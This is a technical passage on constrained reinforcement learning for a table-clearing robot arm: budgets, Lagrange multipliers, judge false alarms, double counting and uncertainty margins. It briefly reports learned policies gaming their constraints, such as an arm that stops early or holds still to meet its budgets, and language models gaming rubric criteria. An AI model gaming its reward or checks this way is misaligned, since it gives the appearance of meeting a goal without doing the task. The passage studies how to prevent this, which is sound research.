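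For CarGoal2, a harder task, *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* also trained a version that split the usual single cost into hazards, vase contact and vase velocity, each with its own budget, multiplier and critic. A critic is a network that predicts future reward or cost, and here each one predicts the whole distribution of its cost. During training, each budget was drawn at random between 0 and 30, so one trained policy could be tested with many combinations of budgets. Each row below averages five training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run.

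| Budgets: hazards, vase contact, vase velocity | Return | Total cost | Hazards | Vase contact | Vase velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.33 | 4.30 | 2.66 | 0.34 | 1.67 |
| 25, 0, 0 | 2.36 | 7.40 | 5.89 | 0.29 | 1.52 |
| 0, 25, 0 | 2.17 | 3.38 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 1.99 |
| 0, 0, 25 | 6.58 | 7.53 | 2.36 | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| 25, 0, 25 | 13.30 | 19.25 | 12.57 | 0.98 | 6.76 |
| 15, 15, 15 | 14.15 | 12.45 | 6.55 | 0.82 | 5.92 |
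| 25, 25, 25 | 16.36 | 27.85 | 13.72 | 2.19 | 14.25 |

(The three costs add up to slightly more than the total, possibly because the benchmark counts some simultaneous violations only once.)

The budgets controlled the costs separately. Raising only the hazard budget more than doubled the hazard cost and left the vase costs about the same. Raising only the vase-contact budget barely changed vase contact, which is rare in this task.

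The effect of relaxing one budget also depends on the other. Compared with setting both budgets to zero, relaxing the hazard budget alone added 2.7 to the return and relaxing the vase-velocity budget alone added 6.9, but relaxing both added 13.6. A tight limit on one cost can keep the policy from using a loose limit on another. For the table-clearing arm, a force budget that allows firm contact may help little if the semantic budget keeps the arm away from most of the table.

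With budgets of 15 each, the return was 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45, compared with a return of 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2 for the version with a single cost. The three budgets allow a total of up to 45, compared with 25 for the single budget, but this larger allowance doesn't explain the advantage, because the policy incurred less cost. The three critics might explain it, since they receive more detailed information than a critic that predicts only the total, and they could have improved learning even under a summed limit. The setting of 15 was also one of 13 combinations tested, which makes its result look slightly better than it should.

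On the two other tasks with several costs, separation made less difference:

| Task | Costs | Separate budgets of 15: return | Separate: total cost | Single budget: return | Single: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 | Hazards, vase contact, vase velocity | 14.15 | 12.45 | 12.5 | 17.2 |
| CarButton2 | Wrong buttons, moving obstacles, hazards | 5.64 | 16.86 | 4.7 | 16 |
| CarPush2 | Hazards, pillars | 5.16 | 9.42 | 5.3 | 12.4 |

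In CarGoal2, with every budget set to zero, the car made no useful progress and still had a total cost of 4.30. With budgets of 25 each, every cost stayed well within its own limit, but the total reached 27.85, above the benchmark's overall limit of 25. A designer who also cares about the total can limit the sum as well as each separate cost.

Choosing budgets after training lets the designer try a new combination by running only new test episodes. The designer can then use the returns and costs to decide how much safety to trade for performance.

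All of these costs come from the simulator, which detects exactly when the car touches a vase, so the results are evidence about separating costs and not about judges. No published study appears to have compared summed and separate budgets on a robot that uses both a judge and force sensing. SafeVLA's objective has several multipliers, but the implementation it describes adds the costs together. The closest work is probably *Objectives as Policies* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), in which a vision-language model chooses cost terms for each stage of a contact task and a planner tries them out in a simulated copy of the scene before the real robot moves. The method outperformed the baselines on four tabletop tasks, which shows that a model can choose useful costs for contact but leaves open whether each cost should have its own limit.

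### When two constraints pull in different directions

Even when each cost has its own budget, there is only one policy to train, so the penalties can interfere. Each cost has a gradient, the direction in the policy's parameters that raises the cost fastest, and training steps the opposite way. Suppose the arm's policy has only two parameters. The gradient of the measured cost is (1, 0) and that of the semantic cost is (−0.8, 0.6), because moving the path away from the mug brings it closer to the laptop. If both multipliers are 1, the combined gradient is (0.2, 0.6). At the same small learning rate, a step against the combined gradient lowers each cost by only a fifth as much as a step against that cost's own gradient.

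If the semantic gradient were (0.8, 0.6) instead, the same changes would protect both the mug and the laptop. The combined gradient would be (1.8, 0.6), so each cost would fall 1.8 times as fast as it would on its own, and the penalties would push much harder against the reward.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure how closely the constraints' gradients align using cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. It is −0.8 for the arm with a mug on one side and a laptop on the other, and 0.8 for the arm that can avoid both at once. They call constraints conflicting when the similarity is below a negative threshold and redundant when it is above a positive one. In principle, adding the gradients should still lead to the best policy, but they argue that in practice conflicting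 constraints can trap the policy near where it started, and redundant ones make it too cautious.

Their remedy, gradient shaping, replaces the sum at each policy update:

1. Put the constraints in random order and keep the gradient of the first one.
2. Go through the others in turn, keeping a gradient only if it neither conflicts with nor duplicates any gradient already kept.
3. Pick one of the kept gradients at random and multiply it by the share of constraints that were kept.

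Yao and colleagues tested this on simulated robots. The robots incurred costs for crossing a boundary or colliding, for going too fast and, in the harder tasks, for going too slowly. The table gives the results for a car trained with PPO-Lagrangian. The car earns reward for following a circular path in Circle and for reaching a target in Goal. Each cell contains the reward, then the worst cost as a multiple of its budget.

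| Task | All gradients added | One gradient picked at random | Gradient shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, two costs | 137 at 0.61 | 233 at 1.85 | 221 at 1.04 |
| Circle, three costs | 18 at 3.13 | 211 at 1.85 | 199 at 0.62 |
| Goal, two costs | 0.2 at 1.12 | 31.4 at 1.03 | 30.6 at 1.11 |
| Goal, three costs | −2.2 at 1.28 | 9.8 at 1.93 | 2.2 at 0.98 |

All three methods have a multiplier for each cost, so the first column shows how badly separate budgets can work with ordinary Lagrangian training. In the three-cost Circle task, the car earned almost no reward and still had a cost more than three times its budget. Gradient shaping did far better there, but picking one gradient at random recovered most of the reward. In the two-cost Goal task, random picking was slightly better than gradient shaping on both reward and cost.

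Gradient shaping is fairly simple with only two costs, such as one from a judge and one from a force sensor. If the two gradients are roughly independent, the method keeps both and picks one at random. If they conflict or duplicate each other, it keeps one at random and halves it. The average gradient points in the same direction as the plain sum, and the method differs from random picking only in sometimes halving the penalty. It isn't obvious why this would reduce the worst cost in the two-cost Circle task from 1.85 to 1.04 times its budget. The multipliers adapt during training, which may explain the reduction, but the result needs an independent check before anyone relies on it for a robot arm.

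No such check seems to have appeared. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) lists gradient shaping as an existing method that handles conflicts among safety constraints. Much of the later work concerns conflicts between the reward and a single cost, as when the quickest route for the glass is over the laptop. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this as a case where a step that raises the reward also raises the cost. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) looks for exploration steps that improve both. Neither covers a conflict between two costs, such as when a mug and a laptop are on opposite sides of the arm. Gradient shaping also requires a separate gradient for every constraint, which Yao and colleagues give as its main limitation, but the extra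 computation is modest with two costs.

An agent that must meet several budgets can also stop doing its task. In the simulated arena of Roy and colleagues, an agent could satisfy any one of five constraints and still reach its goal. With all five at once, it learned to satisfy them but stopped doing the task. Adding a constraint that it reach the goal in 99% of episodes solved this. A table-clearing arm that has learned to hold still could be trained the same way, with a minimum rate of cleared tables alongside its two budgets.

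### How false alarms make a budget unattainable

A judge's false alarms can put a budget out of reach, just as an image score that never falls near zero can. Suppose an episode has 200 steps, all of them safe, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe steps. The expected semantic cost is then

$$200 \times 0.05 = 10$$

for an arm that never does anything dangerous. If the semantic budget is 5, no policy can meet it. With a step size of 0.05, the multiplier rises by 0.25 at every update, reaching 25 after 100 updates and 250 after 1,000.

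The policy will respond to this growing penalty if it can find any way to reduce alarms. If episodes can end early, an arm that stops after 100 steps has only 5 false alarms and meets the budget, whether or not the table is clear. If the judge raises more false alarms when the gripper is near objects, the arm can meet the budget by staying away from all objects.

Roy and colleagues tested what an impossible budget does to training. For the first 7.5 million steps, they required the agent never to touch the ground, which it couldn't do, and then replaced this with a requirement it could meet. The multiplier kept growing, the critic's errors exploded and performance collapsed. Training remained stable when they turned the multipliers into shares of a fixed total:

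$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the adjustable value for constraint $k$, and $a_0$ is a constant that reserves a share for the reward. This prevents an explosion, but an unattainable semantic budget would still dominate the arm's training. If the judge's $z$ rises to 5 while the force constraint's $z$ and $a_0$ are both 0, the judge's cost gets 98.7% of the weight, and the force cost and the reward get about 0.7% each. Training then barely enforces the force budget, even though it remains a separate limit.

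A multiplier can also keep rising because the predicted cost misses real violations. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with a safe and an unsafe action. The unsafe action has the higher reward and a true cost of 1, but the cost model predicts 0 for both. Real violations keep raising the multiplier, but the policy never changes because any multiplier times zero is zero. The same would happen if inspections for water set the multiplier on the semantic cost, but the cost for each step came from a judge that had never noticed the laptop.

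Sometimes the training algorithm fails to meet an attainable budget. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* trained an older method on 16 navigation tasks with a budget of 5, and its average costs on those tasks ranged from 6.1 to 18.1. The paper's own method, UCP, got below 5 on many of the same tasks. To find out why a multiplier is rising, the designer can have the judge score some recorded episodes that a person has confirmed to be safe and others that contain a known hazard. A high cost on the safe recordings means the judge is raising false alarms, and a low cost on the hazardous ones means it is missing harm. If the judge scores both sets correctly, the training algorithm is more likely to be the problem.

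### Setting the budget above the false alarms

Let an episode have $H$ steps, of which $n$ are dangerous. The judge flags a fraction $\alpha$ of the safe steps and misses a fraction $\beta$ of the dangerous ones. The expected semantic cost is

$$J_S = \alpha (H - n) + (1 - \beta)\, n = \alpha H + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\, n$$

The term $\alpha H$ is the false-alarm floor, the cost of an arm that is never in danger. If the designer will tolerate an average of $n^*$ dangerous steps, the budget should be

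$$d_S = \alpha H + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\, n^*$$

With 200 steps, a false-alarm rate of 5%, a miss rate of 30% and a tolerance of two dangerous steps, the budget is 10 + 0.65 × 2 = 11.3. The formula works only if $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1. If they add up to 1, the judge flags dangerous and safe steps equally often, so its score contains no information about $n$.

Most of that budget covers false alarms, so a small error in $\alpha$ greatly changes how many dangerous steps it allows. If the true rate is 6%, false alarms alone average 12 per episode, and the budget of 11.3 is unattainable. If the true rate is 4%, the same budget allows five dangerous steps instead of two. Estimating the rate to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 7,300 safe steps, or 37 episodes, if the errors are independent. Neighbouring frames look alike and tend to produce the same mistake,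 so a real test would need many more episodes.

The false-alarm rate $\alpha$ also changes as the policy learns. Suppose the arm finds paths on which the judge raises false alarms on only 2.5% of safe steps. The floor drops to 5, and the unused part of the budget now allows about nine dangerous steps per episode. The policy can earn more reward by taking those steps whenever a dangerous route has a higher reward. *SB-TRPO* (2025) found something similar when it raised the cost limit of several existing methods from zero to 15 on simulated tasks. On the easier tasks, the policies used the higher limit and became much less safe, with little gain in reward. On the harder tasks, the reward rose modestly. The designer therefore needs to measure $\alpha$ again on episodes from the current policy and lower the budget when $\alpha$ falls.

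Stating budgets as rates avoids one of these problems. Roy and colleagues limit the share of steps on which an event may happen, mainly because a percentage is easier to choose than a total. For the arm, a budget of 11.3 flags in 200 steps becomes 5.65% of steps. Ending the episode early then no longer helps the arm stay within budget, because false alarms still make up 5% of the safe steps in a shorter episode.

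Random errors cause trouble even when they average out to zero and create no floor. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) proves a lower bound for a learner that receives noisy readings of its constraint over $T$ rounds. If the learner guarantees a total violation of at most $B$, there are problems on which its total loss of reward, compared with the best allowed action, is at least

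$$\frac{T}{4} \exp\left(-\frac{4B^2}{\sigma^2 T}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. With 10,000 rounds and $\sigma = 1$, limiting the violation to 50 can cost at least 920 units of reward, while allowing 100 reduces the bound to 46. These are worst cases in a much simpler setting than robot training, but the reason applies generally. A learner that can't yet tell whether an action is allowed has to risk either breaking the limit or giving up reward.

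Noise is a bigger obstacle for limits on single episodes, which were used to exclude the mixture of A and B. A perfectly safe arm averages 10 false alarms in 200 steps, but the number varies, and even if the errors are independent, the limit would have to be 15 for the arm to pass in 95% of its episodes. An arm with five dangerous steps per episode would also stay within that limit about three-quarters of the time. If the errors cluster, because the judge mistakes a vase for a glass of water throughout an episode, the limit would have to be even higher. A force sensor with few false readings can support a strict limit on every episode. A judge's cost can do the same for the laptop only if its false-alarm rate is well below the rate of danger that the designer wants to detect.

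## When is the same harm counted twice, and when should it be?

A knock on the mug can set off both the force sensor and the judge, so the arm may incur two costs for one accident. Suppose that in one episode both signals flag four events, the force sensor alone flags two, and the judge alone flags three. There are nine events, but the force cost is 6 and the judge's cost is 7, for a sum of 13. Under a summed budget of 10, the episode is 3 over the limit, although it would be 1 under if each event counted once. If every episode looked like this and the step size were 0.05, the Lagrange multiplier would rise by 0.15 at each update instead of falling by 0.05.

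Double counting also changes which harms the arm avoids. Preventing an event that both signals count lowers the total by 2, while preventing any other event lowers it by 1. The arm can get back within budget by avoiding either two knocks on the mug or three passes over the laptop. Training therefore makes the arm more careful around objects that both signals cover than around the laptop, which only the judge covers.

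### Ways to count each event once

Let $m$ be the measured cost of an event and $v$ the judge's cost, each between 0 and 1. The table applies five rules to the nine events, with every flag worth 1, and then to two graded events: a light touch with $m = 0.1$ and $v = 0.9$, and a hard knock with $m = 0.8$ and $v = 0.9$.

| Rule | Cost of an event | Nine events | Light touch | Hard knock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
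| Plain sum | $m + v$ | 13 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| Maximum | $\max(m, v)$ | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Judge counts only if the sensor is silent | $m$ if $m > 0$, otherwise $v$ | 9 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Sum minus overlap | $m + v - mv$ | 9 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Half weights | $(m + v)/2$ | 6.5 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The middle three rules agree when flags are all or nothing, but they then give a tap on the mug the same cost as a blow that shatters it. With graded costs, they lose different information. The maximum doesn't depend on force at all here, so if the arm is going to touch the object anyway, touching it gently doesn't lower the cost. Subtracting the overlap keeps a little of the difference between a gentle touch and a hard one.

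Ignoring the judge's score whenever the sensor fires keeps the measured force but discards the judge's estimate of severity, so the robot can lower its cost by making contact. Holding the glass above the laptop for five steps, at a judge score of 0.9 per step, has a total cost of 4.5. If the gripper also brushes the laptop's lid at each step, with a measured cost of 0.1, only the measured cost counts and the total drops to 0.5, although the route is just as dangerous.

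Raising the budget from 10 to 14 to offset the average overlap works only while the overlap stays at four events. Under the higher budget, a policy that learned to avoid the shared events could have 14 separate accidents per episode and stay within it. Half weights have a similar flaw, because they would allow 20 passes over the laptop within a budget of 10.

A better approach is to use either signal to detect an event, then set the event's cost from the signal that best measures that kind of harm. The cost of a knock would come from the measured force, and the cost of a threatened spill from the judge's rating. The designer still has to put the two signals on a common scale, but this approach counts each event only once and preserves the incentive for the arm to move gently.

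### Which flags belong to the same event?

All of these rules assume that somebody has matched the judge's flags to the sensor's, but the two signals rarely fire at exactly the same moment. If the judge flagged each of the four shared knocks three steps before the sensor did, no step would have both flags, and taking the maximum at each step would give 13, the same as the plain sum.

Events also last longer than one step. Suppose the sensor records contact with the mug at steps 40 and 41, and the judge flags every frame from 36 to 42. Adding all the flags gives 9 for a single knock, and counting at most one flag per step still gives 7. If the software instead groups flags that are at most five steps apart, it counts one event.

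Grouping loses information about duration and repetition. A three-second press and a brief tap each count as one event, and two knocks within half a second are counted together as one. An arm that hit something every half second could stretch one event over the whole episode, and every hit after the first would add no cost. The designer can limit an event to about a second and use impulse to give a long press a larger cost. The software should also match flags by object, so that it doesn't merge a touch on the mug with the flag for the glass above the laptop. On a real table, this again depends on object recognition.

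Grouping also complicates learning, because whether a step has a cost then depends on whether an event is already under way. The current image may not show this, so the critic needs it as an extra input.

### Shared events under separate budgets

With separate budgets, the force cost of 6 and the judge's cost of 7 each count an event only once, so overlap doesn't inflate either total. Overlap still matters when the designer sets the limits. If the designer splits a tolerance of 10 events into two budgets of 5, this episode exceeds both, even though it has only 9 events.

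A shared event also has two penalties. If both multipliers are 0.4, preventing a shared event is worth 0.8 to the policy, compared with 0.4 for any other event. This higher value can be correct, because when both budgets are tight, preventing a shared event frees room in both.

The extreme case is two identical constraints, with the same cost $J$ and the same limit $d$. The Lagrangian becomes

$$J_R - \lambda_m (J - d) - \lambda_s (J - d) = J_R - (\lambda_m + \lambda_s)(J - d)$$

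Only the sum of the multipliers affects the policy. If one constraint alone would need a multiplier of 0.6, then 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and 0.3, or 0.1 and 0.5 all work equally well, so we can't tell from the individual values which signal matters more. The duplicate constraint doesn't change the best policy, but summing the two costs under one budget would, because $2J \le d$ halves the harm allowed.

During training, though, both multipliers respond to the same violation, so the combined penalty rises twice as fast as it would with one. Suppose the cost is 2 over its limit, the step size is 0.05, and the policy takes four more updates to react once the penalty reaches 0.6. A single multiplier rises by 0.1 per update and peaks at 1.0. Two multipliers together rise by 0.2 per update and peak at 1.4, so the overshoot is 0.8 instead of 0.4. Until the penalty comes back down, the arm is more cautious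 than its budgets require.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes overshoot and oscillation as inherent to ordinary Lagrangian training. A duplicate constraint makes both worse. The paper damps the swings with PID control, which sets the multiplier using the current violation and its rate of change as well as the accumulated past violations. For exact duplicates, halving both multipliers' step sizes is enough. If the limits differ, the looser constraint's multiplier eventually falls to zero and the duplication disappears by itself.

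### What happens in training with overlapping costs?

No study appears to have measured double counting on a robot with both a judge and a force sensor. The closest evidence is from simulated tasks in which Yao and colleagues paired a cost for collisions or boundary crossings with one for high speed. They call these constraints "likely" redundant because a fast robot is more likely to hit something or leave its area. They also tested Min-Max, which penalises only the cost furthest over its limit, so it resembles the maximum rule applied to whole constraints. The cells below give the reward, then the worst cost as a multiple of its budget, for robots trained with PPO-Lagrangian.

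| Task | Both costs penalised | Only the worst cost | Gradient shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, Circle | 260 at 0.88 | 245 at 1.16 | 272 at 1.03 |
| Drone, Circle | 138 at 0.80 | 164 at 0.98 | 253 at 0.88 |
| Point robot, Goal | 1.5 at 1.03 | 6.8 at 1.39 | 16.7 at 0.84 |

Yao and colleagues attribute the low rewards in the first column to excessive caution. The drone's results fit this explanation, because it stayed 20% below its budget and earned about half as much reward as with gradient shaping. The point robot earned almost no reward and still slightly exceeded its budget, which looks more like failed learning than caution. Overlap made little difference for the ball.

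Penalising only the worst cost helped the drone and the point robot somewhat, but the point robot was still 39% over budget, so on this evidence it isn't a reliable fix.

These costs also overlap only partly. A robot can speed without hitting anything, and the speed limit restricts the reward directly. The table has no run with a single cost, so we can't separate the effect of the overlap from the effect of having a speed limit at all. In another test, Yao and colleagues added constraints with similar speed thresholds and boundary positions, which are closer to true duplicates. Ordinary training and Min-Max both struggled to learn safe policies, while gradient shaping stayed consistent as the number of constraints grew. But that task also penalised driving too slowly, so it mixed near-duplicate constraints with conflicting ones.

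### Overlap hidden inside a judge

Even if a designer removes every overlap between the judge and the sensor, contact can still be counted several times because the judge's own questions may repeat one another. Tayal and Nambi say that no two questions should share evidence, to prevent double counting, but their TurtleBot prompt doesn't fully follow this principle. The question about closeness gets its highest rating when an obstacle dominates the frame and the robot is about to touch it, and the question about contact uses almost the same description for its highest rating.

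Those two questions are worth 10 of the 19 points in the original prompt. The two questions added later, about the obstacle's edge and its overlap with the robot, also peak at contact or just before it. The four together are worth 19 of 28 points, so the share of the score that peaks around contact rises from 53% to 68%. Calibration can't undo this shift because it only rescales the total. If the designer then adds a contact sensor, the same bump raises the cost a fifth time.

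A simple way to avoid double counting is to drop the judge's questions about anything the sensor already measures, if the sensor covers the whole robot. With only a wrist sensor, the judge's question about contact may be the only way to detect a bump against the forearm.

Double counting also affects judges of written answers, where researchers have studied it more. These judges check an answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and add up the points. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which overlapping criteria credit one recommendation repeatedly and the worse answer wins. Rubrics written by a model can be especially repetitive. In one step of a question-answering task, *ARCO* (2026) found seven criteria with exactly the same text. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticises the plain weighted sum for treating criteria as an unordered checklist, and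 adjusts the criteria's scores for dependencies between them before adding them up.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how redundant criteria affect reinforcement learning. The researchers trained language models on medical and scientific questions and left out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the models couldn't rely on gaming any one criterion. Near-duplicates weaken this protection. If three criteria express the same requirement and each independently has a 50% chance of being left out, the requirement disappears only 12.5% of the time. Leaving out all three together raises that to 50%.

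Dropping similar criteria together led to better answers in both subjects and at all three model sizes, as scored by a stronger judge not used in training. This method also removed more of the variation in the reward, but Yang and colleagues report that the difference doesn't explain the whole gain. The result is evidence that duplicate reward terms can affect what a model learns, though it comes from language models gaming a rubric, which is very different from a robot avoiding a mug.

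For one analysis, Yang and colleagues treated criteria as duplicates if their verdicts had a correlation of at least 0.6. The same check is easy to run on a robot's logs, but it can mislead. If each of the nine events takes one step of a 200-step episode, the correlation between the force sensor and the judge is about 0.60, enough to treat them as duplicates. A designer who then discarded the judge would lose three of the nine events, possibly including every pass over the laptop.

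### When two costs are right

Suppose the arm pushes hard against someone who has asked not to be touched. The push may hurt, and it also ignores the person's wishes. A gentle touch would still be wrong, and so would the same push on someone who didn't mind being touched, so the arm should incur a separate cost for each wrong. Under the maximum rule with all-or-nothing costs, the hard push would have the same cost as a gentle unwanted touch.

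A useful test is to imagine fixing the problem one signal detected and ask whether the problem the other detected remains. If the arm had pushed gently, the person could still complain about being touched, so the force and the touch are separate harms. If the arm had never struck the mug, neither the sensor nor the judge would have anything to flag, so the strike is a single harm. The test requires a specific question for the judge. "Did the robot touch someone who had refused contact?" identifies a separate wrong, while "Was this unsafe?" may simply repeat the force reading. If one of the shared events in the nine-event episode were a forceful unwanted touch, the correct total would be 10 instead of 9.

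Agreement between signals can also justify a higher cost because it makes it more likely that an accident really happened. Suppose a knock happens on 1% of steps. As in the earlier example, the sensor detects 90% of knocks and gives a false reading on 1% of safe steps, while the judge detects 70% and raises a false alarm on 5%. A contact reading alone raises the probability of a knock from 1% to 48%. If the judge flags the same step and its errors are independent of the sensor's, the probability rises to 93%.

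The second flag makes the knock more certain without making it any harder. The expected cost keeps these apart:

$$\text{expected cost} = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{both signals}) \times \text{severity}$$

For a mug worth 5, the expected loss is about 2.4 after the contact reading and 4.6 after both flags. More flags that agree could bring it closer to 5 but never above it. Counting the full 5 for each flag would give 10, twice what the mug is worth.

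Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply a similar idea to written answers, treating the pattern of verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality instead of adding points. A small language model trained this way scored 1.7 points higher across four sets of questions than with a standard training method. The method suits criteria that all indicate the same thing, so it could combine two signals of a knock, but it would wrongly merge the injury and the broken request into one quantity.

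Agreement between signals is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, compare this to two blood tests that both detect inflammation, which a doctor shouldn't treat as independent evidence. They derive an upper bound on a judge's error rate of the form $e^{-x/2}$, which shrinks as $x$ grows. If two equally reliable, equally weighted signals have errors with correlation $\rho$, $x$ is $2/(1+\rho)$ times its value for one signal. A second signal therefore doubles $x$ if the errors are uncorrelated, raises it by 25% if their correlation is 0.6, and adds nothing if they are identical.

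Shen and colleagues also tested weights that correct for these correlations. With GPT-4o as the judge, the corrected weights were 73.3% accurate on 350 pairs of answers, compared with 70.0% for equal weights. The difference is only about a dozen pairs, but the corrected weights also did better with a second judge and on a larger set of human preferences. Weights chosen by a language model reached 72.4%, so the correction for correlation may account for only part of the improvement.

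The robot's designer should check whether the judge can see the sensor's result. If the judge's prompt already included the collision, as Tayal and Nambi's prompt for simulated homes does, and the judge only repeated it, the judge's flag would add no evidence and the probability of a knock would stay at 48%.

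## Should an uncertain judge produce a higher cost?

A judge may return different probabilities of harm for the same scene. If the designer queries it three times about the glass near the laptop, it might return 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The designer could use the average, 0.3, or a higher figure to allow for error. Whether the higher figure improves safety depends on why the judge is uncertain and how the policy responds.

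### Where the uncertainty comes from

A judge may be uncertain because the scene is ambiguous. If the gripper's fingers hide the water, nobody could tell from the image whether the glass is full. The judge may also have too little relevant training data, for example when the arm picks up a laboratory flask and the data contained few flasks near electronics. Its answers may also vary between samples, because a vision-language model usually draws its words at random from a probability distribution.

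| Source of uncertainty | Usual estimate | When the estimate fails | What reduces the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scene | Calibrated probability of harm | The calibration data came from different scenes | A second camera or an earlier frame |
| Judge outside what it knows | Disagreement between several judges | The judges share a mistake | Labelled examples or a person's answer |
| Answers vary between samples | Repeated queries to one judge | The judge repeats the same wrong answer | Averaging more answers |

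Different estimates of uncertainty aren't interchangeable. If half of all glasses in such images are full, a good judge always gives a probability of 0.5 that the glass is full. Its answers to repeated queries then have no spread, although the scene is as ambiguous as possible. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) warns that a single confidence score can obscure differences between kinds of uncertainty, which call for different responses. A robot might ask for clarification when an instruction is ambiguous, look again when it doesn't know what an action did, and seek help when none of its available actions has enough support.

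Conformal prediction measures the judge's past errors without separating their causes. Suppose a person counts the dangerous steps in each of 99 recorded episodes and subtracts the judge's total from each count. If the 90th smallest difference is 6, the designer can add 6 to the judge's total for a new episode to get an upper bound that the true count exceeds at most 10% of the time.

This guarantee requires the new episode to come from the same process as the recorded ones, and training breaks that condition because each update changes the policy. The 10% is also an average over all episodes, so the bound could hold whenever the table has only mugs on it and fail mostly when there is a laptop.

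### When the judge is confidently wrong

When a judge is confidently wrong, its own scores give no warning. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision) on 34,912 frames from 25 recordings of mobile robots. The study used distance and contact readings to label each frame safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The models received between 2 and 32 recent images, either alone or with the robot's motion and laser distance readings, giving 96 combinations of model and input.

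No combination recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 out of 1,419. Qwen had the highest accuracy, at 73.4%, but a program that always answered "safe" would have scored 71.6%.

The labels explain part of this failure. The prompt defined "unsafe" as contact, extreme closeness or an unavoidable collision, but left out the distance thresholds, which ranged from 0.35 to 0.6 metres. A model could reasonably call a person half a metre away "potentially unsafe". But with 32 images alone, Qwen recognised only 31% of the frames that were labelled "potentially unsafe". Adding motion and distance readings raised this to 50%, so the extra evidence helped with the warning stage but not with the most dangerous frames.

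With images alone, Qwen tended to be more confident when it was right, with a correlation between confidence and correctness of 0.29 to 0.35. InternVL's correlation was about −0.5 with 26 to 32 images, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. A margin based on InternVL's uncertainty would therefore raise the cost mainly on frames it had classified correctly. When InternVL also received the sensor readings, its correlation with 26 to 32 images became slightly positive, so a designer can't assume that a check on one kind of input holds for another.

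Even Qwen's correlation provides limited reassurance, because it depends mostly on safe frames. Only 4% of the frames were unsafe. A model could be appropriately unsure about crowded but harmless scenes and still be confident that a collision was safe.

Unfamiliar inputs can also increase confidence. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) tested a classifier of human activities on classes held out as unfamiliar. On EGO4D, a set of videos filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, its average confidence was 73.8% on the unfamiliar classes and 66.3% on the familiar ones. They suggest that the new actions resembled known ones, so the classifier confidently assigned them to the nearest known class. A vision-language judge could make the same kind of mistake by treating a flask of acid as a vase.

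### The conservative cost

A conservative cost adds a margin to the average score:

$$\tilde c_t = \mu_t + k\,\sigma_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the mean of the scores at step $t$, $\sigma_t$ is their standard deviation, and the designer chooses $k$. The scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the conservative cost with $k = 1$ is about 0.52.

Now suppose an episode has 100 such steps. The mean total is 30, but the standard deviation of the total depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the errors at different steps:

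$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sigma\sqrt{n\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

If the errors are fully correlated, the deviation of the total is about 22, and adding a margin of one deviation brings the total to about 52. If they are independent, most of them cancel, so the deviation is about 2.2 and the total with the margin is about 32. With a budget of 40, the same scores put the arm over budget under the first assumption and within it under the second.

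The total exceeds 40 once the correlation between errors rises above about 0.21. The real correlation may well be higher, since a judge's mistakes tend to cluster within an episode. The easiest version to program adds the margin separately at each step and always gives 52. A designer who uses it may not notice that they are assuming full correlation.

The designer also has to decide what $\sigma$ describes. The value 0.22 is the spread of single scores around their mean. If the variation comes only from sampling, more queries make the mean more precise, and the margin should shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of queries. But if the scores come from three different judges and only one has detected the laptop, querying the same three again won't show which is right.

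### When does a calibrated probability need a margin?

Suppose that when the fingers hide a glass's contents, the glass is full half the time, and that carrying a full glass over the laptop causes a spill one time in 25. The probability of a spill is then 0.02 and the expected loss is 20, as before. Both figures already include the uncertainty about whether the glass is full. Doubling the cost would make the arm take some detours that cost more than the damage they prevent, so any further margin needs a separate justification.

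#### Holding the budget with stated confidence

A designer may want to be 95% sure that the average cost is within budget. Suppose the budget is 40 and the arm's test episodes have an average cost of 30 with a standard deviation of 20. After 9 episodes, the upper 95% limit on the true average is about 42, so the arm fails. After 100 episodes, the limit is about 33, so it passes. The gap between the limit and the measured average accounts for the uncertainty from having few episodes, and it shrinks as the designer runs more.

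Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, used such a margin to train language models. They trained a cost model on human comparisons to score how harmful an answer is. Training constrained the mean score plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple shrank as the number of samples grew. They then tested each trained model on held-out prompts. If the upper limit on its average cost exceeded the allowed value, the method returned no model.

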